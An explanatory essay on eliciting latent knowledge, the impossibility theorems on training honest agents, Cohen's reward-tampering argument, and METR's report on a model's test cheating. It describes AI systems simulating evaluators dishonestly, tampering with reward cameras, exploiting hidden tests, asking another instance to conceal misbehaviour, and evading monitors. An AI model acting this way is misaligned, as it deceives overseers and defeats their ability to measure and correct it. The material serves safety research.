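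Ordinary training also favours the verdict here, but sometimes only slightly. If the second environment supplies 1% of the data, always matching the truth earns 99.9% of the possible reward overall, and training might produce an answerer that does this. The invariance test compares the environments regardless of their relative sizes, so it rejects the truth if it has enough examples from the second one. An invariance remedy can therefore make this problem worse.

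Removing V from the table doesn't help, because the empty subset and T alone still fail, so the method returns nothing. If the table also records whatever misleads the evaluator, perhaps an answer's length, a learner can reconstruct the verdict from that and the truth.

If the evaluator is right in both environments, T and V cannot be told apart, just like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

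To reach the 100% in the table's last cell, the system must match every verdict, so it must be able to recognise the items that the evaluator gets wrong, such as programs with one particular kind of bug. If the evaluator errs at random on one item in ten, the system can't tell which items these are, and its best policy is to tell the truth and be rewarded on 90% of items.

### Honesty, truth and what developers can reward

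*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general results about this situation using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. Here the decision is the answer and the utility is the reward. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes.

Developers choose a training strategy, which consists of a reward function, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. The reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it directly, although the system may be able to infer it from the other measurements.

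They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest but wrong call for lack of information. A referee who has perfect linesmen but mistakenly thinks they have taken bribes will sometimes do the same because of a bad model of the world.

Honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents learn causal models. An agent with less information still maximises its expected reward by giving its best guess, as long as the reward depends on the truth. Developers could therefore reward honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always recognise them.

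### Goals that training cannot separate

Friedl and colleagues describe an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every possible shift in its environment. It is robustly capable on a set of shifts if its policy is optimal under each of them. Let U be the training reward and Ũ some other utility function. They then define three terms:

- **Goal-environment ambiguity.** U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution used in training.
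- **Substantial divergence.** Under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.
- **Goal misgeneralisation.** The agent is robustly capable with respect to U in training. On new distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to Ũ and does very badly by U.

This definition of goal misgeneralisation is stricter than the behavioural one in *Goal Misgeneralization* because it requires optimal policies. Real agents are never quite optimal, so the CoinRun agents satisfy the definition only approximately. Friedl and colleagues set no threshold for doing "very badly".

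Their Lemma 1 concerns training strategies that may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a strategy may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises.

The proof considers an agent that pursues Ũ perfectly everywhere. Its policies are also optimal for U throughout training because of the ambiguity, so the strategy may produce this agent. But because of the divergence, the agent performs very badly, as measured by U, on some distribution outside training.

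This proof also applies outside question answering. In CoinRun, for example, U rewards touching the coin and Ũ rewards reaching the end of the level.

### Learnable mistakes and perfect feedback

To apply the lemma to ELK, Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the evaluator's best guess about the variable Y in the question. The reward is 1 if the answer equals E. An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with its best prediction of E. This generalises the human simulator, because the evaluator may be a program.

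Theorem 5.1 is about an evaluator that makes mistakes during training. The mistakes are learnable if, for some question in training,

argmax_y P(E = y | question, observations) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | question, observations).

Given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict can differ from the most probable truth. Suppose an engineer judges whether programs are correct and overlooks a certain kind of bug 70% of the time. An agent that can recognise this bug earns a reward 70% of the time by calling such programs correct, and 30% of the time by calling them faulty. If the engineer overlooked the bug only 40% of the time, the truthful answer would earn more. On yes-or-no questions, an agent that knows the truth earns more by answering falsely only where it can recognise cases that the evaluator gets wrong more than half the time, so the evaluator's overall error rate isn't enough to tell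 whether the mistakes are learnable.

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, then by the theorem every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The proof uses a question where the best guess about the truth differs from the best guess about the evaluator's verdict, E. The reward depends on matching E, so the optimal answer is the predicted verdict. A robustly capable agent gives that answer, but it has an accurate model of the world and believes something else, so the answer is dishonest. An agent that always tells the truth earns less than the maximum reward, so it is no longer a candidate.

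Theorem 5.1 assumes that the agent's answer affects only the reward, so the answer cannot influence the evaluator's verdict. An agent that persuades its evaluator with a plausible explanation violates this assumption. Persuasion would be another way to earn rewards for false answers, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Theorem 5.2 assumes perfect feedback in training. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that learns to classify code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. After training, the agent receives code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

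| Code | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no bug | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Training, visible bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| New, subtle bug | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

The theorem is that if the evaluator never errs in training but does err under some other distribution, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator. To prove it, let U reward the most probable truth and let Ũ reward matching E. U and Ũ have the same optimal policies as long as the evaluator is right, so the training environment is ambiguous between them. Their optimal policies differ where the evaluator errs, so the theorem follows from Lemma 1.

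Adding more code of the same kind, all perfectly labelled, would leave the first two rows of the table unchanged. However, Theorem 5.2 establishes only a risk. Unlike Theorem 5.1, it doesn't rule out the honest agent.

### How far the impossibility extends

Friedl and colleagues claim in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Their theorem, however, covers only strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents. Part of their definition of indifference is that, for all the developers know, training might produce either agent. The theorem would therefore not cover a strategy with a known tendency to produce honest agents. Someone who relies on perfect feedback needs a further reason to expect honesty.

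The theorems also assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. In the SmartVault, matching the two sets of variables is part of the problem, because people think about whether the diamond is in the vault, while the predictor may store the contents of each point in space. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent has the right causal variables, in a form that people can ask about, and still find no guarantee that it will report them.

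One reply is that training may favour the honest solution. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway, so translating its understanding into human terms may be the most natural way to answer. But training on human writing also teaches a language model to predict what people would say, which could make the simulator just as easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it's not obvious which reporter training would find.

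There is little evidence either way. In CoinRun, two parts of the same network learned two different wrong rules, so training had no special tendency to find the intended one. But Rajendran and colleagues got more truthful answers from LLaMA, which may mean that the truth is easy to extract from a language model, although the experiment doesn't prove it. Neither experiment compares a translator with a simulator. Friedl and colleagues call for empirical work on how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones.

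If the labels contain mistakes, a preference for the translator has to be strong enough to overcome them. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake favours the simulator, which copies it. As a rough illustration, suppose that training picks the reporter with the shortest total description, counting the bits that specify the reporter and the bits that correct its predictions of the labels. Suppose also that one label in 1,000 is wrong, in a way that the simulator predicts exactly. With 10,000 labels, the translator needs about 114 bits of corrections and the simulator needs none, so training picks the translator only if it is more than about 114 bits simpler. With a million labels, it has to be about 11,400 bits simpler. Neural network training doesn't actually minimise description length, but the example shows how mistakes that accumulate with the data can outweigh a fixed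 advantage in simplicity. If there are no mistakes, training picks the simpler reporter however many labels there are.

Developers can also improve what they observe. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. For code, a large set of hidden tests might serve as the telescope. Suppose such tests set the reward in the second environment of the earlier example and catch everything the evaluator misses. Matching the truth then earns 100% there, and matching the original evaluator earns only 90%, so the invariance test rejects the original evaluator. But matching the hidden tests also earns 100%, so the truth is now tied with the hidden tests' verdict. Theorem 5.2 applies again if the tests are wrong about any code outside the training data. The hidden tests still help, because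 an agent that simulates a better evaluator gives fewer false answers.

A third option is to reward something other than behaviour. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* suggests that interpretability could reveal an agent's internal reasoning, such as a plan to deceive people, and so let them give feedback on it. The theorem about behaviour would not cover such training. But a reading of an agent's beliefs can also be wrong, and an agent rewarded for good readings might learn to produce them without being honest.

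### A magic box and a sheet of paper

The systems in these theorems learn from whatever comparisons the developers provide, but an agent that acts in the world could separate the evaluator's verdict from the truth by itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would do this and then try to control the reward signal.

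The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* summarises the argument for general readers. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- The reward equals the number on the box. This is the distal model, because the box is further from the agent.
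- The reward equals the number that the camera sees. This is the proximal model.

Both models fit all the data so far. To tell them apart, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to make the camera see a 1 forever, and more energy always helps it protect the camera from accidents and people.

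The sheet of paper is an intervention, and the agent's conclusion is correct. The experiment creates the second environment from the earlier example, where the verdict and the truth differ, and shows the agent that its reward follows the verdict. Better methods of causal discovery would only help the agent reach this conclusion sooner.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the five assumptions behind the argument:

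1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The agent can gain enough power to secure its reward against people.

A made-up case shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose the box shows 0.6 at every step, and the agent expects another 1,000 steps and would lose one step's reward by running the experiment. If the proximal model is right, the agent can use the paper to raise each remaining reward by 0.4, for a total gain of about 400. The experiment is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 0.6/400, or 0.15%.

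Cohen says the third assumption would probably fail for an agent that only plays chess. The hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, and the agent can't test that theory well by moving pawns. An agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work needs little extra complexity to represent the proximal model.

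Cohen's interviewers suggest covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent's data would still fit a modified proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button that cancels it. But each such exception makes the proximal model more complicated, so enough of them might lead an agent with a strong preference for simple theories to ignore that model. He thinks this is worth investigating. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, so he doesn't regard the outcome as inevitable. In the published abstract, too, the conclusion depends on "a few assumptions".

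*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay that appeared shortly before the article, objects to the general idea that trained agents want reward. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. If such an agent were rewarded for eating pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. The essay argues that training doesn't normally produce such agents. A reward changes the network so that it more often does what led to the reward, and an agent trained this way may want pizza and never think about rewards.

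The essay is explicitly about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without giving the agent a model of its environment. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that forms hypotheses about its reward and plans to maximise it. The two claims can both be true, but they conflict over whether policy gradient training would eventually produce an agent that reasons about the source of its reward and acts on its conclusions.

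An agent also doesn't have to value reward to tamper with it. If it accidentally covers the camera during training and receives a high reward, training will make it more likely to do so again. Similarly, an evaluation simulator only has to give the answers its evaluator would believe, and it may have no concept of reward.

A different response is to design agents for which tampering is not a useful step towards their goals. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find design principles for such agents. The principles concern an agent's incentives, so they don't by themselves show that training will produce an agent with the intended goal.

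### A model that exploits its tests

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. METR was measuring the model's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A program scores many of these tasks, and the score is meant to show whether the model has done the work.

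GPT-5.6 Sol often obtained the score by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

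The estimated time horizon depends mainly on how METR treats these attempts.

| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gives 11.3 hours. That figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly, and it could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Counting cheating as success gives a result far beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR evaluated the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the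 post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The result is good evidence that a capable language model's score can differ from how well it does the intended task, by a factor of more than 20 on this measure. It doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol has learned to pursue scores as a goal. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat, so the model may sometimes have taken "pass the tests" to be the task. It may also have developed a habit of looking for shortcuts that has little to do with scores. METR was mainly testing what the model could do and didn't try to distinguish these explanations.

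Further experiments could distinguish a model that pursues scores from one that misread its instructions. Researchers could leave the same exploits available in tasks that nobody scores, or state clearly that a correct solution matters more than the score. A model that pursues scores should stop using the exploits when nobody scores the task, but keep using them when told that correctness matters more. A model that misread its instructions should stop once it is told this.

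Penalising detected cheating would not necessarily stop a model from cheating. The penalty depends on a monitor, and if the monitor makes learnable mistakes, the model earns the most reward by cheating in ways the monitor misses. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that this behaviour was visible enough for OpenAI to find and report. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that pre-release testing cannot rule this out, and that checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
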